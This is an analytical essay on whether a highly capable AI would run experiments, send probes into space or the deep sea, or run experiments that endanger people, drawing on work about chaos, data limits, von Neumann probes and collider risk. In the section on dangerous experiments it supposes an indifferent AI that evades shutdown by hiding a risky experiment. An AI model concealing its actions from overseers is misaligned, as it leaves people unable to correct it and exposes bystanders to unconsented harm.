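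How long a project takes often depends less on the number of experiments than on how many must happen one after another. Suppose a project requires 1,000 tests that take a week each. A laboratory that ran them one at a time would need about 19 years, while one that ran them all at once would need a week. If the AI had to see the results of each batch of 100 before designing the next, the project would take ten weeks. Better reasoning could reduce the number of batches, and more equipment could make each batch larger, but each test would still take a week.

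Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI could also redesign the experiment. Instead of ordering many drugs from a laboratory, it might order a single bacterium with the genes to make them all. This is speculation, and the AI might first need many slower experiments to learn how to design such a bacterium. In some fields, then, a more capable AI might run many experiments early so that it could skip others later.

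### Known laws, unknown answers

An AI could know every relevant law and still be unable to calculate the answer. The Schrödinger equation, for example, describes how electrons behave in ordinary materials. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. To describe them all together on a grid with only ten points in each direction, a computer would have to store about 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

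Physicists therefore use approximations, and the more accurate ones usually take much longer. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons for one common method, and with the fourth power for a more accurate one. Suppose a supercomputer needs one minute for 100 electrons with the first method and 100 minutes with the second. For 10,000 electrons, the first method would take about two years and the second about 19,000 years.

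Making the material and measuring it may take an afternoon. The experiment wouldn't reveal any new law, but it would give the AI an answer that would take too much computation to work out. An AI that understood physics perfectly could therefore still have good reasons to run experiments.

A more capable AI would probably find better approximations and so need fewer measurements. Nobody knows how much better the approximations could get. There might be shortcuts that people have missed, though perhaps not for every problem. Quantum computers could help with certain calculations in chemistry, but they wouldn't make every hard problem easy.

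Rough calculations are useful even when they can't settle a question. Materials scientists simulate thousands of possible materials crudely, discard most of them, simulate the rest more carefully, and make only the few most promising. An AI could use the same method to choose which places to explore. Errors in the simulations would matter less if the AI used them only to pick good candidates than if it used them to predict exactly what it would find at each place.

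### Twenty more days

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors in predicting the future. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every two days. An AI then builds instruments that are 1,000 times more precise. The improvement in its forecasts is:

Extra forecast time = doubling time × log₂(improvement in precision)

Multiplying by 1,000 is almost the same as doubling ten times, so the forecast stays useful for only about 20 days longer. Instruments a million times more precise than the originals would add about 40 days. To add a year, the AI would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise.

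Physics also limits how precise a measurement can be. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom is as large as the bumpers. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the atomic scale, so no amount of intelligence could predict such a system for long.

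*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* puts the limit for weather forecasts at about two weeks. It accepts that chaos would restrict a superintelligence, but argues that such a system could still outsmart people. Some long-range predictions also remain possible despite chaos. We can be confident that London will be warmer in July than in January, even though we can't say whether it will rain there on a certain day next July.

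A commenter on the forum version of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objects that the better an intelligent agent can control what happens, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. A good pinball player, for example, uses the flippers instead of trying to work out the next 12 bounces in advance.

But the player has to keep watching the ball. Control replaces a long forecast with a series of short ones, each of which needs a recent observation. An AI steering a fleet through changing ocean currents would need daily readings from ordinary instruments for as long as the fleet was at sea. It would gain little from a single survey, even an extremely precise one.

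### Facts about one particular place

Nobody could work out from the laws of physics whether a crate in a particular shipwreck still holds its cargo, because those laws allow both an empty crate and a full one. An AI might find a clue in the ship's papers or a salvage company's records, but if none of the available evidence is connected with the crate's contents, the AI can't learn about them by thinking. Yudkowsky acknowledges this limit too, writing that a bit carries no information about something with which it has no correlation.

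Such connections can be indirect. Large underwater mountains pull water towards them, so satellites can detect them by measuring the height of the sea's surface. A more capable AI might find many more clues like this in existing data, and could then cancel some of its expeditions. But a small rock on the seabed leaves no detectable trace on the sea's surface.

In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that China wants an AI to plan an invasion of Taiwan by playing war games in a simulation. The simulation would have to include how many troops Taiwan has, where they are, what secret weapons its allies have and how its soldiers feel. The AI couldn't deduce these facts from first principles, and China couldn't hold practice invasions to collect them.

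Lee is responding to people who expect AI to master the real world as it mastered chess, by practising against itself. A chess game played on a computer is a real chess game, but launching a simulated rocket is a different and probably easier problem than launching a real one, because the simulator's designers had to leave things out.

Engineers need to know how real rockets fail before they can tell what is safe to leave out of a simulator. Fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course, but engineers who overlook this in their design may also leave it out of the simulator, and the simulated rocket will then fly perfectly. Lee argues that gathering real-world data is often a precondition for a good simulation rather than an alternative to it.

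This is a serious problem for the engineer whose simulation was right 95 per cent of the time. That figure can only come from comparing the simulation with real results. If the simulation was never tested in conditions like those in the trench, it might be much less accurate there, which would make the expedition more valuable.

Simulation can work well when people have already collected the data. Waymo, the self-driving car company, said in 2021 that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Waymo used the real miles to check and improve the simulator. Lee's examples show why an AI would need some real observations, but not that it would need as many as people do.

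### Practice that nobody has recorded

An AI may also need experience to acquire a skill. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that an AI can't become good at most things without practising on real problems. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. Reed predicts that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at its own tests without becoming much more capable outside it.

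Reed's explanation is that the internet contains descriptions of most tasks but few records of anyone doing them. Programming is an exception because code is both the work and the record of it. For most other tasks, training a language model is like trying to teach a machine chess from commentary alone. He argues that learning more from each example wouldn't help if there were no examples.

Some of the missing data don't exist anywhere. Companies can't know whether customers will buy a new product until they offer it, and the customers may not know either. Reed therefore expects AI companies to need slow and expensive contact with the real economy before they can build a system that is superhuman at everything.

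*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, disagrees about how long this would take. It considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and rapidly improved their own software. It expects they would develop a way of learning that needed no more examples than a person does.

Forethought argues that AIs could develop methods of learning inside a data centre, because such methods transfer much better than the skills they produce. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but the same training method, AlphaZero, can master either game. Evolution shaped human learning for a life of hunting, yet people use it to study string theory.

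A system that learned this efficiently would still need examples of real work, but it could get them quickly. Four months of recordings from 1,000 people in the same job would provide more than 300 years of experience. Forethought expects data limits to slow the rapid improvement of AI software but not stop it, and would be surprised if they made that improvement take more than twice as long. It guesses that AI would then learn to do most work in competitive industries within about a year. Genewein and colleagues likewise suggest that a shortage of data could slow progress without being a fundamental barrier.

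Reed and Forethought agree that an AI would need real-world data, and disagree mainly about how much and how fast the AI could collect it. Forethought's argument is convincing for jobs that many people already do. It is much weaker for exploration, because there are no recordings of people working in a place where nobody has been. An efficient learner would get more out of a first visit than a person would, but a person or a machine would still have to go there.

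### Fewer experiments or more?

A more capable AI should usually need fewer experiments than people do to answer any single question. The difference would be largest where old data already contain the answer, or where the AI could find a good approximation to laws it already knows. It would be smallest for facts about places that have little in common. If 1,000 lakes under the ice all formed in the same way, the AI might learn a great deal about the rest by sampling a few, but if each had its own history, it might have to sample nearly all of them.

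But the AI might ask many more questions. If it investigated 100 times as many questions as people do and needed a tenth as many experiments for each, it would run ten times as many experiments. The questions could also get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the long-running growth in the power of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They expect that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

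Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long a very capable AI would take to develop a particular technology. Without such estimates, we can't say whether an AI would run more or fewer experiments than people do.

Greater ability could also make each observation more valuable. If the data from one dive let people answer one question worth 20, but let an AI answer ten such questions, the dive is worth 200 to the AI. If losing the explorer counts as a loss of 1,000, the highest risk worth taking would rise from about 1.8 per cent to 16.5 per cent. The AI might therefore have a stronger reason than people to make the first dive, even if it needed far fewer dives overall.

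## Would it send probes to space or the deep ocean?

Some facts about a distant moon or an ocean trench aren't in any archive or simulation, so an AI that needed them would have to send a probe. The deepest trench is only about 11 kilometres below the surface, but people have seen almost none of the deep seafloor. The nearest star after the sun is about 40 trillion kilometres away, though telescopes can study it. Space also contains far more matter and energy than Earth, and the published arguments for sending probes are mostly about those resources.

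### One successful probe

Von Neumann probes copy themselves, so an AI would need to build only one that worked. Bostrom argues that the probe's descendants could gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe, provided nobody else lives there. Because the AI would have to build so little itself, expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were only slightly useful.

He applies this even to a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could use matter from elsewhere to build computers that work out better ways to use the planet, and to keep strengthening the planet's defences. Each addition would help less than the one before, but new resources would keep getting easier to obtain, so the AI might never stop acquiring them.

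Bostrom argues that an AI that discounts the future would still have reason to keep launching probes. Resources it gains in the distant future count for almost nothing today, but it discounts the resources it spends on a launch then in the same way. If a launch is worthwhile now, a similar launch will be worthwhile in 100 million years.

The AI spends resources on a probe at launch and gains nothing until it arrives, so a long journey is worthwhile only if the AI discounts future gains very little. At half the speed of light, a probe would reach the nearest star in about eight and a half years. With a discount factor of 0.99 a year, resources there would keep about 92 per cent of their value. Reaching the Andromeda galaxy would take at least 2.5 million years, so even with a factor of 0.999999 a year, its resources would keep only about 8 per cent of their value.

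An AI that cares only about its home planet would also need its colonies to send some benefit back. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away from us, so colonies there would have to burn most of their matter to send the rest home. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) estimates that, on generous assumptions, about 8 per cent of the reachable mass would remain. That is still about 2,700 times the mass of the AI's home supercluster (a large group of galaxies).

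Bostrom allows several exceptions. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks cheap spacecraft or can't turn raw matter into anything useful. An agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. An agent that suspects it is in a computer simulation may have different priorities, depending on what kind of simulation it thinks it is in.

### Six hours of sunlight

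Bostrom's argument assumes that a probe can be built with few resources. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) try to show that this is possible. Their two main assumptions are that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and that they will be able to automate any task they can perform.

Their self-copying machine weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They compare it to an acorn, which can weigh as little as one gram but grows into a solar-powered factory for making more acorns. But an acorn has soil, air and water to work with, while the machine would probably land on an asteroid. Their upper limit for the weight is a 500-tonne design from 1980.

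Robots take apart Mercury to power the launches. They begin with one square kilometre of solar panels and turn half of the planet's material into solar collectors that orbit the sun. Each batch of collectors provides energy to mine material for the next, so the work speeds up. Mercury is gone in about 31 years, and most of it is removed in the last four. The collectors then power launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, that fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach, so the probes need rockets only to slow down.

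| Launch speed | Rocket for slowing down | Probe's mass | Galaxies within reach | Launch energy, as time collecting sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours |

Launching the 500-tonne machine to every target would take 938 to 11,400 years of collected sunlight. This is a huge amount of energy, but the delay is short compared with the journey, so the conclusion doesn't depend on making the machine as small as an acorn.

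It depends much more on dust. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate how many probes the AI must launch for one to arrive on average:

Probes needed = e^(distance × probe's cross-section × density of dangerous grains)

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes are needed for each of the most distant galaxies, and they allow for 40. If the losses are independent, 40 probes give about a 73 per cent chance that at least one arrives. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it from 31 to more than 700 trillion. They say that such an error in the dust estimate would make it difficult to travel beyond our local group of galaxies. They consider the dust and the efficiency of the rockets the weakest parts of their design.

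The calculation shows that known physics probably allows expansion into space with very few resources, but not that anybody will be able to build the probes. Nobody has yet made a machine that can copy itself from raw rock.

### Resources or knowledge?

An AI that wants resources could gain an enormous amount from space. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book on superintelligence, gives his estimate that the matter and energy within reach could support at least 10⁸⁵ computer operations, enough to simulate 10⁵⁸ human lives.

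Armstrong and Sandberg give five motives for a civilisation to expand into space, none of which is a desire to learn something. Some groups might want to colonise space, and others might want to escape from a dominant group. The dominant group might send "police probes" ahead to stop them. Spreading out would also protect a civilisation from disasters such as a nearby supernova or a war, and claiming the universe first would prevent others from taking it.

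An AI that wanted knowledge would have a separate reason to send probes. For example, telescopes on Earth can't show whether microbes live in the ocean beneath the ice of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons. If life had started there independently, it would probably be common elsewhere, so the AI should expect more rivals. To investigate, the AI would need a lander, instruments and a radio, but no machines that copy themselves.

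An AI driven by curiosity would gain less and less by going much farther. A probe sent to Andromeda could not report back for at least 5 million years, and the expansion of the universe would eventually cut off contact with more distant galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilisation that valued shared knowledge would gain little by expanding far beyond its own supercluster. However, galaxies it could never hear from would still benefit a civilisation that wanted as many happy minds as possible. An AI that wanted resources could therefore go much farther than one that was only curious.

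Even an AI that only wanted resources might explore first. The plan with antimatter rockets calls for 165 billion probes, and a wrong assumption about dust could ruin it. *Superintelligence 8* reports that Sandberg has suggested measuring large dust particles between the stars and galaxies more precisely. A few scout probes could take these measurements before the AI took a planet apart.

### Waiting for a colder universe

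Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a civilisation might do best to gather resources and then wait for more than a trillion years. They call this aestivation, the name for what some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. The argument rests on the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit of memory:

Minimum energy = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is a physical constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the computer's waste heat. The faint radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, its temperature will level off at roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and the same energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits.

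In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply that computers don't have to release their waste heat into this radiation. Suppose an AI has two lumps of matter at different temperatures. It can use the heat flowing from the hotter lump to the colder one to erase its computer's memory, until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase this way depends on the lumps and not on the temperature of space, so the AI gains nothing by waiting. The present universe is full of such temperature differences. Waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used it up.

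The reply seems right about the present universe, but both papers favour expanding early. In the original proposal, the civilisation gathers its resources before it goes to sleep. Bennett and colleagues argue that the cooling of space gives the civilisation another reason to control as much matter as possible.

Sandberg and colleagues mention one reason to stay at home. If waiting allowed the same energy to power 10³⁰ times as much computation, the Earth alone could eventually power more computation than the whole observable universe could today. A civilisation with limited goals might be satisfied with that, although it would risk losing its planet to a more expansive neighbour. This argument relies on a gain from waiting that Bennett and colleagues dispute.

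Sandberg and colleagues also suggest that an advanced civilisation would have little left to learn by staying awake, because it would mostly have "seen it all". This is more plausible for laws of nature than for particular places, where new volcanoes can erupt and new species can evolve. They allow that some exploration might continue during the wait, with the explorers reporting back at the end.

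### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart expects advanced intelligence to lose interest in outer space. Smart's *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing, and ends up somewhere like a black hole. On this view, sending probes might not be worth the resources. It could even be unethical, because a civilisation that received one might become more like the sender, and the universe would lose some of its variety.

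Smart (2021), in *The Goodness of the Universe*, bases this partly on his view that the most complex networks in history have always moved towards smaller scales. But a technology can shrink and spread at the same time. Computer chips now hold far more transistors per square millimetre than they did fifty years ago, and the buildings that house them are far larger.

To explain why we see no aliens, Smart's hypothesis also has to hold for every advanced civilisation. Armstrong and Sandberg think such agreement is hard to believe, since a single exception could send probes everywhere. A particular AI could still turn inward if it valued simulations or mathematics and already had enough energy. But if it always wanted more computing power, it would eventually have to look outside for more matter.

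Vinn (2026) argues in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?* that a mind with boundless memory, immortality and infinite senses would have no use for a technological civilisation. A mind that could already sense everything would have no use for probes either, but no AI that people might build would start out with that ability.

### Distant copies and unknown neighbours

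An AI that spread across the galaxies would gradually lose control of its copies. A speaker on the 80,000 Hours podcast similarly says that people will eventually be too far apart to coordinate, and may want to settle some rules for all their descendants before then. An AI could build rules into its probes, but the more copies it made, the more likely it is that at least one would turn against the original's goals, and this AI could have colonies in 4.13 billion galaxies.

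Armstrong and Sandberg are less worried about this because the probes they propose would fly directly to their targets. No colony would be more than about two generations of copying from the original, so goals would have few chances to drift. The most distant colonies, if they rebelled, could never return to attack because the expansion of the universe would keep them away. Nearby colonies would be more dangerous, so an AI that feared its own copies might send instruments to other stars but not machines that could reproduce.

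Armstrong and Sandberg argue that even a civilisation with no use for other galaxies might claim them, in case another civilisation took them and used them against it. They expect other civilisations to reason the same way, which makes it more urgent to claim them first.

An AI wouldn't easily find out whether it had such rivals. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago, and we have seen none. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that, given how much we don't know, we may well be alone in the observable universe. But Armstrong and Sandberg say that visitors could probably hide if they wanted to. An AI that took this possibility seriously might spend a long time looking through telescopes before launching anything that could reveal its location.

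### The unseen seafloor

The deep ocean offers much less to explore than space, but an AI could reach it in hours. In *How little we've seen*, Bell, Johannes and colleagues (2025) estimate that people have observed 2,130 or 3,823 square kilometres of the deep seafloor, directly or on camera, depending on the method used. The larger figure is about a tenth of the size of Belgium. The estimates are based on 43,681 records of dives made since 1958 to depths of 200 metres or more.

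People have seen an estimated 0.0006 to 0.001 per cent of the deep seafloor, which covers 66 per cent of the Earth's surface. The true area seen may be considerably larger, because oil companies and others have records that aren't public. But even if it were ten times as large, we would have seen only about a hundredth of one per cent of the deep seafloor.

The places people have seen are also unrepresentative. Five countries carried out 97 per cent of the dives. Nearly half the dives in underwater canyons were in one canyon off California. About three-quarters of the ocean is between 2,000 and 6,000 metres deep, but the share of dives that went below 2,000 metres fell from 58 per cent in the 1960s to 26 per cent in the 2010s.

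An AI that learned about the seafloor from existing records could therefore be confidently wrong. In 1971, a standard reference work described life in the deep ocean as extremely sparse. Six years later, an expedition near the Galápagos Islands found hydrothermal vents, which are hot springs on the seafloor, surrounded by animals that live without sunlight. These vents cover only about 50 square kilometres worldwide. If people had chosen their dive sites at random, the seafloor they have seen so far would include, on average, less than 600 square metres of vents.

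Random searching would also be very slow. Using the higher estimate, each dive has shown about 0.09 square kilometres of seafloor. At the rate of the 2010s, it would take around 3 million years to see the whole seafloor once. A million vehicles that each made one such dive a day would need about ten years. Few goals would justify this, and an AI would probably first use sonar and chemical sensors to decide where to look.

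### What a dive costs

JAMSTEC (2025), Japan's marine research agency, lists a lower charter price for uncrewed dives than for crewed dives from the same ship. The *Yokosuka* costs 8.3 million yen a day without a vehicle, 8.8 million with the uncrewed vehicle *Jinbei*, and 11.3 million with the crewed submersible *Shinkai 6500*.

*Shinkai* adds about six times as much to the price as *Jinbei* does, but hiring it with the ship costs only 28 per cent more than hiring *Jinbei* with the ship, because the ship is the larger expense. The ship also costs more than the vehicle in Ireland. The Marine Institute's *Vessel Rates* (2025) lists daily charges for researchers of €13,000 for *Holland I*, a vehicle that a pilot controls through a cable, and €21,500 for the larger of the institute's two ships.

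Removing the people from the submersible therefore saves much less than removing the ship would. Suppose an AI thinks each day of diving with *Jinbei* has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding something valuable. At the full price, the find would have to be worth about 8.8 billion yen to justify the search. If *Jinbei* could work from shore for the 488,000 yen it adds to the ship's daily price, a find worth about 490 million yen would be enough. Companies are already working towards operating without crewed ships. Maritime Magazines' *Vessel & Vehicle Announcements* describes robots that work from an uncrewed vessel, which reduces the need for expensive crewed ships and allows work all year round.

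Such savings matter most to an AI with a low estimate of what it will find, and they make the vehicle easier to risk.

### Who would want what is down there?

Scientists mostly go to the deep ocean to learn. According to the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Dive Statistics* (2025), the American submersible *Alvin* had made 5,340 dives by the end of 2025. Of those dives, 39 per cent were for biology, 30 per cent for geology or geophysics, and 14 per cent for chemistry. Most of the rest were for tests, training or searches.

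An AI that wanted to cure diseases could have a strong reason to study deep-sea animals. Bell and colleagues write that treatments for HIV, breast cancer and Covid-19 are based on compounds from marine sponges, and that researchers have found thousands of other compounds with possible medical uses. The AI would need samples as well as pictures. *First visual occurrence data for deep-sea cnidarians in the South-western Colombian Caribbean* notes that researchers can use underwater video to identify only large organisms that don't swim away.

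An AI that wanted to build hardware would be interested in seabed minerals. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, an area of about 6 million square kilometres in the Pacific, contains lumps of metal-rich rock called nodules. But mining a known deposit isn't exploration, and the AI might need only a quick survey to find the richest patches. Mining might also destroy species that nobody had described, which would matter to an AI that wanted medicines or knowledge but not to one that wanted only metal.

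An AI that relied on undersea data cables would have reason to learn where earthquakes and landslides could break them. One that wanted to know how life begins might study hydrothermal vents, which some researchers consider a likely site of life's origin. Its findings there could also help it decide what to look for on Europa.

The ocean offers less safety than space does. A computer on the seafloor would be hard to find and sheltered from storms, but a disaster that destroyed the planet would destroy it too. An AI that only had to make 32 paperclips, or calculate the digits of pi for a week, would probably find nothing in the deep ocean worth the cost of hiring a ship for a day.

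### Who chooses the destination today?

Today's robotic explorers have some freedom over how they work but very little over where they go. NASA's Perseverance rover can steer itself around rocks on Mars. The older Curiosity rover has software called AEGIS that picks rocks for its laser to analyse, using criteria that scientists have set. In December 2025, Perseverance also drove two routes planned by Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose AI model. Claude chose the points along each route from orbital images, and engineers checked the commands in a simulation before sending them. But people chose the planet, the landing sites and the scientific questions.

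People also make these decisions for deep-sea exploration. The US National Deep Submergence Facility operates the crewed submersible *Alvin*, the cable-controlled vehicle *Jason* and the autonomous vehicle *Sentry*. Its expeditions begin with proposals from researchers. Ocean Science & Technology reports that scientists use survey data to choose promising targets for *Alvin*, and that the National Science Foundation, a government agency, pays for more than 90 per cent of its science and operations each year.

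Even an autonomous underwater vehicle usually follows a plan that somebody wrote before the launch. According to an older report from the National Academies, controlling one remotely isn't practical without a cable. In some experiments, software has made more of the decisions. In 2019, people chose to explore Kolumbo, an undersea volcano near the Greek island of Santorini, but planning software chose which sites a robotic vehicle visited there, and the vehicle's arm collected a sample without a pilot.

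These systems don't choose whether to go to Mars or the seafloor, so they aren't evidence of whether an AI would want to. Developers give them more freedom mainly where communication is slow or impossible. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover that waited for instructions at every rock would get very little done. A probe at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for a reply to each message. It would have to choose its own targets, and whoever sent it would have to decide before launch which risks it was allowed to take.

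## Would it run experiments that endanger people?

Unlike a probe breaking up near another star, an experiment on Earth could kill people who had no part in the decision to run it. That danger would restrain an AI only if its goals gave those people some weight, it had a constraint against endangering them, or it expected their reaction to hinder its plans.

### Three AIs and one microbe

Suppose an AI could learn how to make a better vaccine by breeding a dangerous microbe in a laboratory near a city of 10 million people. It expects the findings to save 100 lives. There is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the microbe will escape, and an escape would kill a million people. On average, the experiment would kill 10 people and save 100.

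An AI that was indifferent to people would ignore both figures and run the experiment if the findings served its goal. This indifference could arise without its developers intending it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that gets reward only for moving a box across a room, and so knocks over a vase in its way. The paper points out that an objective covering only one part of a large environment may amount to indifference about the rest.

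The risk of being shut down might still deter the indifferent AI from a dangerous experiment, as it might from an unauthorised expedition. But the AI could avoid that risk just as well by hiding the experiment as by cancelling it.

An AI that counted every life equally and maximised the expected number saved would run the experiment, because it would save a net 90 lives on average. It would refuse only if the chance of an escape were above 1 in 10,000.

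A third AI might follow Howard's rule against imposing a large enough risk on people without their consent. It could refuse even if the findings would save 5,000 lives. But its decision depends on what counts as "large enough". Each resident has a one in a million chance of dying. If the AI considers that too small to need consent, it will run the experiment, even though it would kill 10 people on average. If it requires consent for any risk at all, a single resident could stop it from running the experiment, or even from driving a van through the city. This AI would probably need some institution to decide on everyone's behalf.

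Developers already give some systems constraints that don't depend on weighing harms against benefits. Anthropic tells its model Claude never to give significant help with a bioweapons attack. It also wants Claude to put human oversight above ethics for now, because current models can make mistakes. Anthropic says that fixed rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. A new kind of experiment could easily be such a situation.

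### The collider debate

Physicists have already had to decide whether to run experiments that some people feared would destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Critics worried that a collision might create a black hole, set off a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light, or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself.

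The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, particles from space that cause similar collisions. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Dar, De Rujula and colleagues used astronomical evidence of this kind to calculate that running RHIC for ten years had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of causing a strangelet catastrophe. They called this limit "safe and stringent".

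In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the CERN panel's upper limit on the chance of a catastrophe at RHIC by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit from Busza and colleagues allowed for 60,000. Kent argues that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. De Rujula, who led the CERN panel, called the multiplication "absurd". Kent defends it by arguing that rational people normally treat a small chance of a huge loss as at least as bad as losing the expected amount for certain.

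These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and Kent says the true risk is zero if current physics is right. Even at the limit of 2 in 100 million, an AI that maximised the expected number of lives saved would have run RHIC if it expected the discoveries to save more than 120 lives.

Human rules can be far stricter. As Kent summarises them, British rules on nuclear waste did not accept a risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. He calculates that, by the same standard, the risk of killing everyone would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. The limit for RHIC was about two million times higher. The nuclear waste rules cap the risk whatever the benefits, but the AI would weigh deaths against lives saved, so it could accept a risk that those rules would forbid.

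An AI that required consent might also have run RHIC if it considered only the risk to each person. Kent compares a 2 in 100 million risk of death to an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack.

The AI that counted lives could also be much stricter than people. Kent roughly estimates that destroying the Earth would prevent 10¹⁷ future lives. If the AI counted these, the same limit would allow for 2 billion expected deaths, and it would probably refuse. But Kent accepts that a discovery might have enormous unforeseen benefits for future people, which could make the AI more willing to run the experiment. Its decision would then depend on guesses about the distant future that nobody can check.

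People haven't been consistent either. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, but that calculations put it slightly lower. Kent can't see how any calculation could have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested Compton made the number up "off the top of his head".

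### When the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full calculation is:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe | sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe | flawed)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 1 in 10,000, the total risk is about 1 in 10 million. That is a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A correction could also lower the estimate, but almost any other figure would be higher than one this low.

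Ord and colleagues think serious flaws are at least this common. They cite an estimate by Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The strangelet calculation for RHIC took about 30 steps. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step, it would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong.

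The safety argument for RHIC contained a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found after the collider had been running for five years. The argument took the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but even if they often destroyed planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be on one that had survived. Although the experts had trusted an unsound argument, Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the flaw and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year.

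Experts can also disagree widely about more ordinary risks. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers estimated about 1 in 100. The shuttle's record was close to the engineers' estimate.

Several independent arguments that an experiment is safe are more reliable than one. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety report relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate, while its 2008 report relied on cosmic rays. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) argues that any black holes would evaporate almost immediately. It adds that if some didn't, cosmic rays would already have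 left similar ones inside the Earth and stars without harming them. But Kent warns that such arguments aren't fully independent, because interpreting the astronomical evidence also requires theory.

Very small risk estimates deserve particular suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if such an argument had only a one in a billion chance of being flawed, and the danger in that case were one in a billion, the total risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is far higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

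One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. This seems right for pencils, but it is hard to decide where a danger becomes plausible enough to count. An AI that could imagine more ways for things to go wrong might have to take seriously some dangers that people would dismiss.

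### Would a more capable AI make fewer mistakes?

Ord and colleagues divide a safety argument into its theory, its model of the particular experiment and its calculations. The whole argument is sound only if all of these are good enough:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

A highly capable AI should be very good at avoiding calculation errors and could have another program check its proofs. Suppose an argument has a 0.3 per cent chance of a calculation error, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an inadequate model and the same chance of an inadequate theory. If the AI eliminates the calculation errors, the chance of a flaw falls from about 0.32 to 0.02 per cent. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 when the argument is flawed, the total risk is still about one in 50 million, 20 times the report's estimate of one in a billion.

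Models and theories are harder to check by thought alone. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy. A more capable AI might have noticed the omission. But finding an error in a theory could require new observations, and the dangerous experiment might be the only way to get them.

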